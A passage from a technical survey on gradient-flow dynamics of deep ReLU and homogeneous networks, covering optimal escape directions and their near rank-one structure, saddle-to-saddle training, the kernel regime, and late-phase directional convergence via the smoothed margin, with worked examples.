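These runs used random inputs with random labels, and KKT points of higher rank do exist. In the earlier three-layer example with inputs $(1,0)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$, the two rows of the first matrix stay 127 degrees apart. Every ratio of their lengths gives an escape direction of speed 1, the largest value of $G$ on those inputs, so the rank-two directions are as fast as the best rank-one directions.

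### The fastest direction in very deep networks

Bantzis and colleagues prove that the optimal escape direction is nearly rank one in the later layers of a deep enough ReLU network. The theorem allows any data, any widths, several outputs and any differentiable loss. Let $g$ be the matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, taken at output zero, which for the square loss is $-y$. No direction can have a speed above $\|X\|_F\|g\|_F$, because the layer norms multiply to at most 1 on the sphere. Let $s_*$ be the optimal speed and define

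$$\kappa=\frac{\|X\|_F\|g\|_F}{s_*}\ge1,\qquad c=\kappa\sqrt{2\ln\kappa}.$$

For every layer $l>c^2$, each of the following is at most $8c/(\sqrt l-c)$:

- the share of the squared singular values of $W_l$ that lies outside the largest one;
- the same share for the matrix of the layer's outputs on the training set;
- the share of the squared inputs to the layer's ReLUs that the ReLUs set to zero.

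The bound on the squared singular values falls like $l^{-1/2}$, so the other singular values are smaller than the first by a factor of order $l^{-1/4}$. Because of the third item, the ReLUs in late layers act almost as the identity on the training data.

The constant $c$ does not get worse with depth, since the optimal speed never decreases when layers are added. The proof builds a deeper network from a given one. The output is a sum over the neurons of the last hidden layer, and moving all their weight to the neuron that contributes most per unit of weight cannot lower the speed. This neuron's output is nonnegative, so additional ReLU layers with a single weight of 1 pass it on unchanged. Each added layer increases the squared norm by 1, and the squared radius of the sphere also grows by 1 per layer.

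The proof of the theorem combines two propositions. One applies to any weights of squared norm at most $L$ whose NCF value is at least some $s_0>0$. A layer with Frobenius norm 1 transmits a signal at full strength only if the signal matrix has rank one, because

$$\|W_lZ\|_F\le\|W_l\|_F\,\|Z\|_{\mathrm{op}},$$

where $\|Z\|_{\mathrm{op}}$ is the largest singular value of $Z$. Every layer whose input has higher rank wastes some of the signal. The total waste cannot exceed the factor $\|X\|_F\|g\|_F/s_0$, or the output would be too weak to have the assumed value. So for any $p$ between 0 and 1, at least $(1-p)L$ layers have outputs whose share outside the first singular value is at most

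$$\frac{2}{pL}\,\ln\frac{\|X\|_F\|g\|_F}{s_0}.$$

This does not locate the layers.

The other proposition gives the location, but only at the optimum. Suppose the input matrix is a rank-one matrix with nonnegative factors plus an error of norm $\varepsilon$. Without the error, the fastest network attains the maximum possible speed for that input, and every layer must be rank one and lose nothing at its ReLUs. The error changes the value by at most $\|g\|_F\varepsilon$, so the optimal network must still come close to the maximum, which forces every layer to be rank one up to an error proportional to $\varepsilon$.

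To prove the theorem for layer $l$, we take $p=l/L$. Some layer no later than $l$ then has nearly rank-one outputs. These outputs are nonnegative because they come out of a ReLU, so their leading singular vectors can be chosen nonnegative too. The remaining layers form an optimal network for this input, and the second proposition covers all of them. The share outside the first singular value is of order $1/l$, so $\varepsilon$, which is a norm, is of order $l^{-1/2}$.

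### Eight points on a circle

The theorem gives no control over the first few layers, and an example from Bantzis and colleagues shows that these layers can have higher rank. The training data are eight equally spaced points on the unit circle, with label $+1$ on the four points on the axes and $-1$ on the four diagonal points. The model is a three-layer ReLU network with at least four neurons in each hidden layer.

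A rank-one direction has speed $|G(u)|$. (Rank-one layers with entries of both signs can also use the mirror-image neuron $\sigma(-\langle u,x\rangle)$, but dividing the weight between the two neurons does not beat the better one.) Let $\phi$ be the angle from $u$ to the nearest axis. The neuron responds to the axis point at angle $\phi$, to the diagonal points at $45°-\phi$ and $45°+\phi$, and to the axis point at $90°-\phi$. This gives

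$$G=\cos\phi-\sqrt2\cos\phi+\sin\phi,$$

which rises from $1-\sqrt2$ at $\phi=0$ to $\sqrt2-1$ at $\phi=45°$. The best rank-one speed is therefore $\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$. A neuron centred on one point cannot avoid responding to the two neighbours, which have the opposite label.

A second hidden layer makes it possible to single out points. The weights are

$$W_1=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_3=1,$$

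with any further neurons at zero. Each matrix has Frobenius norm 1. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=|z|$, the network computes

$$f(x)=\tfrac14\max(0,\,|x_1|-|x_2|),$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the coordinates of $x$. This is $\frac14$ at $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ and zero at the other six points. Both active points have label $+1$, so the NCF is $\frac12$, and this rank-two direction beats every rank-one direction. From $r_0=0.01$, the weights become infinite at time 200 along it, compared with about 241 along the best rank-one direction.

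Bantzis and colleagues define the example through the loss derivatives, which are $+1$ on the axis points. For the square loss, this means those points have label $-1$. The printed weights then have NCF $-\frac12$, so the last weight has to be $-1$. They suggest labels with the opposite sign in a footnote, and the printed weight is right for those. A rotation by 45 degrees exchanges the two labellings, so the speeds are the same.

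They compare only values, but the weights above are also an escape direction in the strict sense. The four diagonal points have $|x_1|=|x_2|$, so the second-layer neuron is at its kink on all of them. If the ReLU has slope $1/(2\sqrt2)\approx0.354$ there, which the Clarke subdifferential allows, the gradient of the NCF is half the weight vector in every layer. The kink is harmless because the ascent pushes the neuron back towards it whether the neuron turns on or off for all four points.

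In the networks with smooth activations that Rawal and DeWeese study, by contrast, the output grows along a single input direction during the first escape, even if the target combines several features. They assume a nonzero correlation between labels and inputs. The eight points don't satisfy this assumption, because opposite points have the same label and so $\sum_iy_ix_i=0$. On these data, the NCF of a linear network is zero everywhere, so the network has no escape direction.

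### How much the depth theorem guarantees

The eight-point data give a sense of the constants. The inputs and the labels each have norm $\sqrt8$, so with a speed of $\frac12$,

$$\kappa=\frac{8}{1/2}=16,\qquad c=16\sqrt{2\ln16}\approx37.7.$$

If the optimal speed stays $\frac12$ as layers are added, the theorem applies only beyond layer $c^2\approx1{,}400$. Since a share can never exceed 1, the bound $8c/(\sqrt l-c)$ is informative only when it is below 1, which requires $\sqrt l>9c$, or layers beyond about 115,000. A faster direction at greater depth would lower both thresholds, but at a speed of 1 they would still be about 270 and 21,600.

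The proposition about wasted signal gives a much stronger bound on the same data. In a network of 100 layers with speed $\frac12$, the first singular value accounts for at least 89% of the sum of squared singular values in the outputs of at least 50 layers. The construction that adds layers does even better, since it extends the three-layer solution to any depth at speed $\frac12$ with rank two in the first matrix and rank one in all the others. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that optimal directions have this form in general, with a finite number of high-rank layers at the start and exactly rank-one layers after them. If the optimal speed stops increasing beyond some depth, their construction already gives one such optimal direction.

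For networks of ordinary depth, the theorem gives no information for nearly all data. At layer 6, the bound is below 1 only if $\kappa$ is below about 1.035, meaning that the optimal speed is within about 3.5% of its ceiling. The speed is also at most $\|X\|_{\mathrm{op}}\|g\|_F$, since the first layer has norm 1, so the input matrix would itself have to be almost rank one.

### What gradient descent finds

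An optimal direction matters for training only if gradient descent reaches it. Bantzis and colleagues tested whether it does on the eight points, running projected gradient descent from random weights on the sphere $\|\theta\|^2=3$ for three-layer networks of different widths. They counted a run as successful if its speed exceeded $\sqrt2-1$, the limit for rank-one directions. The fraction of successful runs rose with the width. Their explanation is that a wider network is more likely to start, by chance, with a group of neurons that resembles the fast solution and then outgrows the rest.

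Finding the optimal direction is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, so Bantzis and colleagues note that a network might need exponentially many neurons in the worst case. Their experiments maximize the NCF directly, so they do not test whether training on the actual loss from small weights leads to the same direction.

In a further experiment, Bantzis and colleagues did use ordinary training. They trained a six-layer ReLU network without biases, with 1,000 neurons in each hidden layer, on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The loss was cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss to several classes. With six layers, the direction turns at a rate proportional to $\|\theta\|^4$, so they set the learning rate to $10/\|\theta\|^4$ to cancel the slowdown that small weights cause.

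The loss curve had two plateaus. After the network left the first, a single singular value stood out in every layer, most clearly in layers 4 to 6. A second singular value emerged towards the end of training. In runs on CIFAR-10, the later layers also tended more strongly towards low rank. The plateaus were less distinct in four-layer networks than in six-layer ones.

The pattern agrees qualitatively with the theorem, but the bound is too weak to be informative at this depth, and it is unknown whether the network left the origin along its optimal direction. The starting weights had standard deviation 0.001, so each hidden matrix between two layers of 1,000 neurons started with a Frobenius norm of about 1 and a largest singular value of about 0.06. The outputs were tiny because random matrices spread their norm over many directions, but the total norm of the weights was already about 2.2.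 One singular value can therefore come to dominate the output while the random remainder still accounts for a good part of the norm, in which case the weight vector as a whole has not converged to an escape direction.

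## Whether early structure lasts until the data are fitted

Early-phase theorems stop applying while the weights are still tiny, when the outputs are of order $\delta^L$ and the loss has hardly moved from its value at the origin. Late-phase theorems assume that the loss is already small. The total logistic loss over $n$ examples begins near $n\ln2$, and the late-phase theorem for deep ReLU networks applies once it is below $\ln2$. With 100 examples, the loss must first fall from about 69.3 to below 0.69. Almost all of the learning happens between the two phases, and no theorem covers that period for deep ReLU networks trained from small weights.

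The network might never fit the data. In the three-point example of Boursier and Flammarion, early alignment itself leaves the network stuck at a positive loss. A network that does fit the data could lose its early structure on the way, and then a theorem about the early phase would imply little about the trained network.

### Two-layer networks followed to the end

Lyu, Li and colleagues, in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (2021), analyze the training of a two-layer leaky ReLU network under the logistic loss, from small Gaussian weights to infinite time. They assume that a hyperplane through the origin separates the classes and that the data are symmetric (for every input $x$, the training set also contains $-x$ with the opposite label). They also assume that no input is orthogonal to $\mu=\sum_iy_ix_i$ and that gradient flow has a unique solution from certain starting points near the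 origin.

The symmetry removes the kinks from $G$. If $\alpha$ is the slope for negative inputs, then $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=(1+\alpha)z$, so each pair $x,-x$ contributes a linear term. Every neuron then turns towards $\mu$ or $-\mu$. From that point the network behaves like one with two neurons, because the neurons in each group are multiples of a single vector and stay so under gradient flow. The argument fails if either group is empty, which happens with probability $2^{-(m-1)}$, or about 0.2% for ten neurons. Lyu and colleagues prove that the two-neuron network converges in direction to the linear classifier with the largest margin. No two-layer leaky ReLU network has a larger normalized margin on such data.

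The neurons stay grouped until the end of training, but their direction changes. With positive examples $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$ and their mirror images, the neurons first turn towards $\mu$, which points along $(2,1)$, 26.6 degrees from the horizontal axis. The max-margin direction is the horizontal axis, so the neurons must later turn back by 26.6 degrees.

One step of the proof can be reused for deep networks. For any fixed time after the escape from the origin, a small enough initialization brings the network as close as desired to the two-neuron path. But the final direction is reached only as time goes to infinity at a fixed initialization, and the two limits need not agree. Lyu and colleagues connect them with a theorem for definable homogeneous networks of any order, including deep ReLU networks. If the weights are large enough and close enough to a direction that locally maximizes the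 normalized margin, gradient flow converges to a nearby direction with the same margin. Applying this to a deep ReLU network would require showing that its path leads close to such a direction.

Early structure can also last when the network would do better without it. Lyu and colleagues take any linearly separable dataset, with max-margin separator $w_*$, and add three positive examples: $Hw_*$ with a large $H$, and $\varepsilon w_*\pm Kw_\perp$ with a small $\varepsilon$, a large $K$ and $w_\perp$ perpendicular to $w_*$. When trained from small balanced weights, the network converges to a single leaky ReLU neuron along $w_*$. Its decision boundary is linear, and its margin is smaller than the best available.

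A possible explanation can be inferred from the function $G$. The point $Hw_*$ dominates $G$ near the origin, so positive neurons turn toward $w_*$ and grow at a rate proportional to $H$. Negative neurons turn toward $-w_*$, where leaky ReLU passes on only a fraction $\alpha$ of the signal, so they grow at $\alpha$ times that rate. With $\alpha=\frac12$, by the time the positive neurons have grown from $10^{-8}$ to 1, the negative ones have reached only about $10^{-4}$. The other two added points then keep the positive neurons aligned with $w_*$, because any tilt reduces the output on one of those points.

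### When fitting does not force alignment

In the linear case above, the best classifier has aligned neurons. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* studies a case where the loss does not favor aligned neurons, with Gaussian inputs, labels given by a linear function $\beta\langle\theta_*,x\rangle$, and the square loss. With four or more neurons, infinitely many networks fit this function exactly using neurons that are not aligned with $\theta_*$. Two opposite neurons compute $\sigma(\langle u,x\rangle)-\sigma(-\langle u,x\rangle)=\langle u,x\rangle$, and several such pairs can add up to the target. The gradient is zero at these solutions, so training would never leave them.

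Training from small weights nevertheless ends near the aligned solutions. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent that updates both layers on one example at a time, drawn from a fixed dataset. The initial products $|a_j|\|w_j\|$ are of order $\varepsilon^4$ for a parameter $\varepsilon$. With high probability, every neuron comes within an angle of order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ of $\theta_*$ or $-\theta_*$ and stays there until the network fits the target to an error of order $\beta\varepsilon$. In a run with 1,000 neurons in the plane, the largest such angle stayed below 0.05 radians from step 4,340, and the loss fell below $10^{-6}$ at step 6,440.

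The early phase also fixes how the neurons divide the work. Neurons with the same output sign end up with shares of the total proportional to the square of

$$\tfrac12\bigl(|a_j(0)|+s_j\langle\theta_*,w_j(0)\rangle\bigr),$$

where $s_j$ is the sign of the output weight. Suppose two positive neurons start with $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$ and equal norms, one pointing along $\theta_*$ and the other at a right angle to it. They end with 80% and 20% of the total. In 20 runs at each of the widths 4, 16 and 64, the logarithms of the predicted and observed shares had a correlation of at least 0.948. The theorem ends at the fitting time and makes no claim about what happens if training continues.

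### Neurons that turn again

With orthogonal inputs, training can be analyzed through several plateaus. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* assumes orthonormal inputs, the square loss and balanced initial weights of size $\delta$. It also assumes that a neuron whose response to an example reaches zero never responds to that example again. When time is sped up by a factor $\log(1/\delta)$ and $\delta$ goes to zero, the weights jump from one saddle point of the loss to the next and stand still in between. In each jump, one neuron grows from zero to its final size, and it then fits all the remaining examples to which it responds and whose labels match its output sign.

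Suppose there are four examples, all with label 1. Neuron A responds to examples 1, 2 and 3, neuron B responds to examples 3 and 4, and both have positive output weights. Under this rule, with a loss averaged over the examples, the logarithm of A's norm grows at rate $\sqrt3/4$ and that of B's at rate $\sqrt2/4$. A's norm reaches order 1 at time $2.31\ln(1/\delta)$. If $\delta=10^{-8}$, B's norm is then about 0.03.

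A now fits examples 1 to 3, so example 3 has no residual. B had pointed along $x_3+x_4$, but it turns 45 degrees to $x_4$ while still small and reaches ordinary size at time 3.04. So B's first alignment was temporary, and its final direction depends on which examples it responded to at the start and on which neuron grew first.

With a random start, each neuron can fit a given example with probability $\frac14$, since it must respond to the example and have the right output sign. All $m$ neurons miss the example with probability $(3/4)^m$, so 33 neurons are enough to cover 100 examples with probability above 99%. The resulting network has a larger norm than necessary: in the four-example case, half the squared norm of the weights is $\sqrt3+1\approx2.73$, compared with 2 for a single neuron that responds to everything. In general, each new neuron fits about half of the remaining examples of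 its sign, so the neurons' contributions to the squared norm shrink geometrically. With high probability, half the squared norm is at most $5(\sqrt{n_+}+\sqrt{n_-})\max_i|y_i|$, where $n_+$ and $n_-$ count the positive and negative labels. For labels of comparable size, this is within a constant factor of the minimum.

In all these settings, the analysis relies on properties of the data to handle the ReLU's kinks. Symmetric and Gaussian inputs make the kinks' effects cancel, and orthogonal inputs let a neuron's response to one example change without affecting its response to another. The inputs to deeper layers are produced by training, and nobody has found comparable conditions for them.

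### Deep smooth networks up to the first saddle

Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin*, start where their early-phase theorems end. They assume a definable network, homogeneous of order $L\ge2$, with a locally Lipschitz gradient, which excludes ReLU. The loss must be convex in the output with a bounded second derivative. The starting direction must lie in the stable set of a KKT point $v_*$ of the NCF with $N(v_*)>0$. This point must also satisfy a second-order condition,

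$$L\,N(v_*)-b^\top\nabla^2N(v_*)\,b\ \ge\ \Delta>0\qquad\text{for every unit vector } b\perp v_*,$$

which makes it a strict local maximum on the sphere.

Suppose training started exactly on the ray, at $\delta v_*$. It would leave the origin after a wait of about $\ln(1/\delta)/(2N(v_*))$ for $L=2$, or $1/\bigl(L(L-2)N(v_*)\,\delta^{L-2}\bigr)$ for $L>2$. Subtract the wait and let $\delta$ go to zero, and these trajectories converge to a single path $p(t)$. It leaves the origin along $v_*$ and then bends wherever the full training loss takes it. Kumar and Haupt prove that training from any start $\delta\theta_0$ in the stable set follows the same path, after its own wait, with an error of order

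$$\delta^{\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{\Delta}{2L^2N(v_*)+\Delta},$$

over any fixed length of time. If $p(t)$ converges to a saddle point, training comes arbitrarily close to that saddle for small $\delta$.

The early-phase theorem alone does not imply this. Its alignment error stays fixed as $\delta$ shrinks, while trajectories stay near the origin longer, so two nearly aligned trajectories might separate before they escape. Kumar and Haupt use the second-order condition to show that the alignment error shrinks like a power of $\delta$.

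In their example, the network outputs $w_1^2x_1+w_2^2x_2$, the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have labels 4 and 1, and the loss is $(w_1^2-4)^2+(w_2^2-1)^2$. Both weights start at the same value, of order $\delta$. The first escapes from near zero at about $\ln(1/\delta)/16$ and the second at about $\ln(1/\delta)/4$, which is 0.43 and 1.73 for $\delta=0.001$. Between these times, the weights stay near the saddle $(2,0)$, where the network fits only the first data point and the loss is 1. They end at $(2,1)$ with zero loss, but $p(t)$ converges to the saddle, so the theorem describes training only up to the neighbourhood of that saddle.

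The example also shows that the error bound is conservative. Here $N(v_*)=8$ and $\Delta=12$, so $\beta=3/19\approx0.16$, whereas the error of the explicit solution is of order $\delta^{3/4}$. For $\delta=10^{-8}$, ignoring constants, the bound $\delta^\beta$ is about 0.05 and the actual error is $10^{-6}$.

### Weights that stay at zero

Kumar and Haupt examine whether the weights that are zero at $v_*$ stay zero along the path $p(t)$. If all the incoming and outgoing weights of a hidden neuron are zero, they stay zero throughout training. This is because the gradient of the incoming weights is proportional to the outgoing weights, and the gradient of the outgoing weights is proportional to the neuron's output, which is zero. The result holds for any data, and Kumar and Haupt note that it can also be proved for ReLU.

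At a KKT point where the NCF is positive, a hidden neuron's incoming weights are zero exactly when its outgoing weights are. The zero neurons of $v_*$ therefore stay at zero along $p(t)$, and in training they stay small until the network reaches the first saddle. The theorem covers linear networks and activations $\max(x,\alpha x)^p$ with $p\ge2$. In a three-layer run with squared activations, each weight matrix had one nonzero row or entry before the escape and the same pattern at the next plateau. Such matrices have rank one, so in this case low rank also lasted until the first saddle.

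Kumar and Haupt ran the same experiment on two- and three-layer ReLU networks. More neurons were active than with squared activations, and neurons whose weights were small before the escape appeared to stay small until the next plateau. Kumar and Haupt judged this from plots of the weights in individual runs.

An extension to ReLU would have to deal with the second-order condition as well as the missing Lipschitz gradient. The condition fails whenever the KKT points form a continuous family, because the NCF is constant along the family and $\Delta$ must be zero. Shifting weight between two ReLU neurons with the same direction leaves the output unchanged, so this happens in any ReLU network with room for a second copy of an active neuron. It also happens in linear networks with two or more neurons in a hidden layer, although the theorem formally includes them. This is an inference from the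 definition. The two-layer proof of Lyu and colleagues avoids the problem by following the whole family, with the initial weights determining each neuron's share.

### From one saddle to the next

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* studies what happens near such a saddle. Neurons with nonzero weights at the saddle are called active and the others dormant, and the dormant weights start at size $\delta$. Under assumptions described below, the active weights stay near their saddle values for a time of order $\delta^{-(k-2)}$, where $k$ is the order of the network in the dormant weights. During this time, the dormant weights stay small and either converge in direction or shrink towards zero. The limiting direction is a KKT point of a new NCF, which uses the residuals at the saddle instead of the labels, and the leading part of the network's dependence on the dormant weights instead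 of the whole output.

In that leading part, a dormant neuron receives the signals of the active neurons in the layer below and passes its output to the active neurons above. Connections between two dormant neurons affect only higher-order terms, and they are zero at the KKT points with positive value. For an activation of power $p$, the order $k$ is therefore $p+1$ at any depth. With $p=4$ and three layers, the order is 21 at the origin but only 5 at a later saddle, so depth slows the first escape far more than the later ones.

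The formula also implies that, to leading order, dormant neurons do not influence one another and their inputs hardly change. These two properties help make two-layer networks tractable, and neither holds at the origin of a deep network. For ReLU the same formula would give order two, as in a two-layer network, provided that the active neurons are away from their kinks. These are inferences, and the theorem does not cover ReLU, because it requires $p\ge4$ for ReLU-type activations, or a pure power $x^p$. Kumar and Haupt also observe that with ReLU-type activations the new NCF can vanish entirely, in which case the higher-order terms determine the direction.

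The theorem assumes the active weights are at a local minimum of the loss with the dormant weights held at zero. It also assumes that, near that minimum, the gradient is not too small relative to the remaining loss (a Łojasiewicz inequality with a restricted exponent). Kumar and Haupt verify this for one simple case.

Even for smooth networks, the results do not yet combine into an account of training from one saddle to the next. The theorem on the first saddle bounds the size of the dormant weights on arrival but gives no information about their direction, which determines the next KKT point. After escaping a later saddle, gradient descent approaches another with a similar pattern of zeros, but this too is an observation from experiments. Kumar and Haupt base a training algorithm on this behavior. It starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with prescribed weights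 and trains again.

### The conjectures for deep ReLU networks

Linear networks are the model for what should happen next. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* gives an explicit time for the jump at which each component of the target appears. With initial weights of scale $\rho$ and time in units proportional to $\log(1/\rho)$, the component with singular value $\sigma_i$ appears at time $1/(2\sigma_i)$. Between jumps, the network computes the sum of the components that have already appeared, so its rank rises step by step.

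Bantzis and colleagues conjecture a similar sequence for deep ReLU networks. If gradient descent leaves the origin along the optimal escape direction, the layers that are nearly rank one at that point should remain so until the next saddle. The network's complexity, measured by its bottleneck rank, should then increase one step at a time.

The bottleneck rank of a piecewise linear function $f$ is the smallest $k$ for which $f=h\circ g$, where $g$ and $h$ are piecewise linear and $g$ has $k$ outputs. The function $x\mapsto(|x_1|-|x_2|)\,(1,2)$ has bottleneck rank one, because a single number determines both outputs, but its first layer needs rank two. The conjecture thus allows a few early layers of high rank, followed by many layers that carry only $k$ numbers.

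By this definition, every function with a single output has bottleneck rank at most one, since $g$ can be $f$ itself and $h$ the identity. For binary classification with one output, the conjectured increase in rank therefore cannot continue past one. Yet the three-layer ReLU network in Kumar and Haupt's experiment had one output and still reached a saddle after leaving the origin. A further inference is that counting plateaus in such networks would need some other measure of complexity, perhaps the number of distinct neurons in the early layers.

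In linear networks, rank one persists because gradient flow never leaves the set of balanced rank-one weights. ReLU networks in general conserve only one number per neuron. Bantzis and colleagues point out that the full matrix conservation law holds at layers whose inputs to the ReLU are all nonnegative, and their depth theorem shows that late layers nearly satisfy this condition at the optimal escape direction. A complete argument would also have to show that those inputs stay nonnegative while the weights grow to ordinary size. The initial error is also harder to reduce, because a smaller initialization makes the layers of a linear network as close to rank one as desired, whereas the theorem for ReLU also requires great depth.

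The evidence is experimental. In the MNIST run, a second singular value emerged towards the end of training, and Bantzis and colleagues also cite earlier runs of deep ReLU networks with several plateaus. These results fit the conjecture, but a second singular value in the weights does not measure bottleneck rank, and nobody has tracked bottleneck rank from saddle to saddle.

### Very wide networks and the kernel regime

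Deep ReLU networks can provably reach low loss without going through the early phase. If the network is very wide and its initial weights are large, each weight needs to change only slightly to fit the data, so training is almost like training a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at initialization. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training.

A network with four scalar weights shows the effect of initialization scale. Let $f(x)=(uv-u'v')x$, with all weights starting at $s$, so the output starts at zero. To reach $f(1)=1$ from $s=10$, each weight has to change by about $0.025$, or 0.25%. From $s=0.01$, $u$ and $v$ have to grow about a hundredfold. As in the $s=10$ case, the neurons of a wide network in the kernel regime stay close to their initialization. They keep nearly the same random directions, so they don't align.

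Bantzis and colleagues cite convergence guarantees for this regime from 2019 and describe the theory as essentially complete. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Chen, Cao, Zou and Gu for deep ReLU networks on linearly separable data, for which a width polylogarithmic in the number of examples is enough. If such a guarantee brings the logistic loss below the late-phase threshold, the late-phase theorem applies from then on, and the two results together would describe all of training for a deep ReLU network. The weights must eventually leave the neighbourhood of their starting values, because the logistic loss approaches zero only as they grow without limit.

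This approach starts from the wrong kind of initialization for studying early structure, so a convergence proof in the kernel regime does not show where a network started from small weights will end up. Bantzis and colleagues also note that networks outside the kernel regime can learn some functions that networks within it cannot.

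## Directional convergence of deep ReLU networks late in training

Once the training loss of a deep ReLU network is low enough, the direction of its weights converges, however the network got there. Ji and Telgarsky proved this in 2020, building on the margin analysis of Lyu and Li. Unlike the early-phase theorems, the result covers ReLU networks of any depth with every layer trainable. It rests on five premises:

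1. For each fixed input, the output is a locally Lipschitz function of the weights and homogeneous of some order $L>0$.
2. The output is definable in an o-minimal structure that contains the exponential function.
3. There are two classes, and the training loss is the sum over the examples of the exponential or logistic loss $\ell$.
4. The weights follow gradient flow, with the Clarke subdifferential at kinks.
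5. At the starting time the training loss is below $\ell(0)$, the loss of a single example at output zero. This is 1 for the exponential loss and $\ln2$ for the logistic loss.

Networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers without biases satisfy the first two premises. Adding biases or skip connections keeps a network definable but breaks homogeneity. The theorem has no condition on the width or initial weights. Lyu and Li assume slightly less than definability, and their results also cover other losses with exponential tails, including cross-entropy.

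The premise on the loss requires more than correct classification. If a network gives each of 100 examples $q_i=y_if(x_i;\theta)=1$, it classifies all of them correctly, but its total exponential loss is 36.8. With equal outputs, each $q_i$ would have to exceed 4.61 for the exponential loss and 4.97 for the logistic loss to meet the premise. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so the premise stays true once it holds. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), which restates the theorem for two-layer ReLU networks, gives the threshold as $1/n$. That is correct for an exponential loss averaged over the examples, but the average logistic loss has to be below $\ln2/n$. At an average logistic loss of $0.9/n$, a single example could account for nearly all the loss and be misclassified, with $q_i\approx-0.38$.

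### The smoothed margin

The normalized margin, the natural quantity to follow, can fall during training even after the loss has passed the threshold. An example constructed for this report is a network with two weights and output $a^2x_1+b^2x_2$. The training set has 100 copies of the example $(1,0)$ and one example $(0,1)$, all with label 1. When training under the exponential loss reaches $a^2=8$ and $b^2=6$, the loss is 0.036 and the normalized margin is $6/14\approx0.43$. The 100 copies still contribute most of the gradient, so $a$ grows faster than $b$, and the margin falls to about 0.375. After that, the single example dominates the gradient, and the margin rises towards its maximum of $\frac12$.

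Lyu and Li replace the smallest $q_i$ with a function of the loss. The smoothed margin is

$$\tilde\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\ell^{-1}(\mathcal L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L},\qquad\text{which is}\quad\frac{\log(1/\mathcal L(\theta))}{\|\theta\|^L}\quad\text{for the exponential loss.}$$

The numerator is the value of $q$ at which a single example would produce the whole training loss by itself. It is positive exactly when the loss is below $\ell(0)$, which is where the threshold comes from. For the exponential loss, $\mathcal L$ lies between $e^{-q_{\min}}$ and $n\,e^{-q_{\min}}$, where $q_{\min}$ is the smallest $q_i$. Hence

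$$\bar\gamma-\frac{\log n}{\|\theta\|^L}\le\tilde\gamma\le\bar\gamma,$$

and the two margins merge as the weights grow. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) uses a soft margin with an error of the same order to study other optimizers.

The smoothed margin never decreases. To see why, split the velocity of the weights into a radial part, which changes only their norm, and a sideways part, which changes only their direction $\hat\theta=\theta/\|\theta\|$. Let $\nu=\sum_iq_ie^{-q_i}$. Euler's identity gives $\frac12\frac{d}{dt}\|\theta\|^2=L\nu$, so the radial speed is $L\nu/\|\theta\|$. The sideways speed is $\|\theta\|\,\|d\hat\theta/dt\|$. Under gradient flow the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed:

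$$-\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}=\frac{L^2\nu^2}{\|\theta\|^2}+\|\theta\|^2\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\right\|^2.$$

Every $q_i$ is at least $\log(1/\mathcal L)$, and therefore $\nu\ge\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)$. Differentiating the logarithm of the smoothed margin and inserting this bound gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\tilde\gamma=\frac{-d\mathcal L/dt}{\mathcal L\log(1/\mathcal L)}-\frac{L^2\nu}{\|\theta\|^2}\ \ge\ \frac1\nu\left(-\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}-\frac{L^2\nu^2}{\|\theta\|^2}\right)=\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{\nu}\left\|\frac{d\hat\theta}{dt}\right\|^2\ge0.$$

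Radial motion lowers the loss enough to at least offset the growth of $\|\theta\|^L$ in the denominator. Any change in the direction of $\theta$ then makes the smoothed margin $\tilde\gamma$ strictly larger. In the two-weight example, $\tilde\gamma$ is 0.24 and rising when the ordinary margin is falling from 0.43.

### Why the weights grow without limit

Below the threshold a homogeneous network has no stationary points, because the negative gradient always has the positive inner product $L\nu$ with the weights. Training therefore cannot get stuck there, as it does at a positive loss in the three-point example of Boursier and Flammarion. It could still slow down so much that the loss levels off above zero, and the monotone margin rules this out. Since $\tilde\gamma$ is at least its starting value $\tilde\gamma_0$, the norm satisfies $\|\theta\|^L\le\log(1/\mathcal L)/\tilde\gamma_0$. The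 radial part of the motion alone then gives

$$-\frac{d\mathcal L}{dt}\ge L^2\,\tilde\gamma_0^{2/L}\,\mathcal L^2\left(\log\frac1{\mathcal L}\right)^{2-2/L}.$$

If the loss levelled off at a positive value, the right-hand side would stay above a positive constant, and the loss would eventually become negative. So the loss goes to zero, which forces the norm to infinity.

The growth is extremely slow. Lyu and Li show that, up to constant factors,

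$$\|\theta(t)\|\sim(\log t)^{1/L},\qquad\mathcal L(t)\sim\frac{1}{t\,(\log t)^{2-2/L}}.$$

A network with a single weight shows where these rates come from. Let the output on the only example be $w^L$, with label 1 and the exponential loss. Then $\frac{dw}{dt}=Lw^{L-1}e^{-w^L}$, and $q=w^L$ obeys

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=L^2q^{2-2/L}e^{-q}.$$

The exponential factor dominates. For large $t$ the solution is

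$$q\approx\log t+\left(2-\tfrac2L\right)\log\log t+2\log L,$$

so $w=q^{1/L}$ grows like $(\log t)^{1/L}$, and the loss $e^{-q}$ has the rate above. For $L=3$ and a start at $w=1$, the weight reaches 2 at time 26, 3 at about $7.7\times10^8$ and 4 at about $2.8\times10^{24}$.

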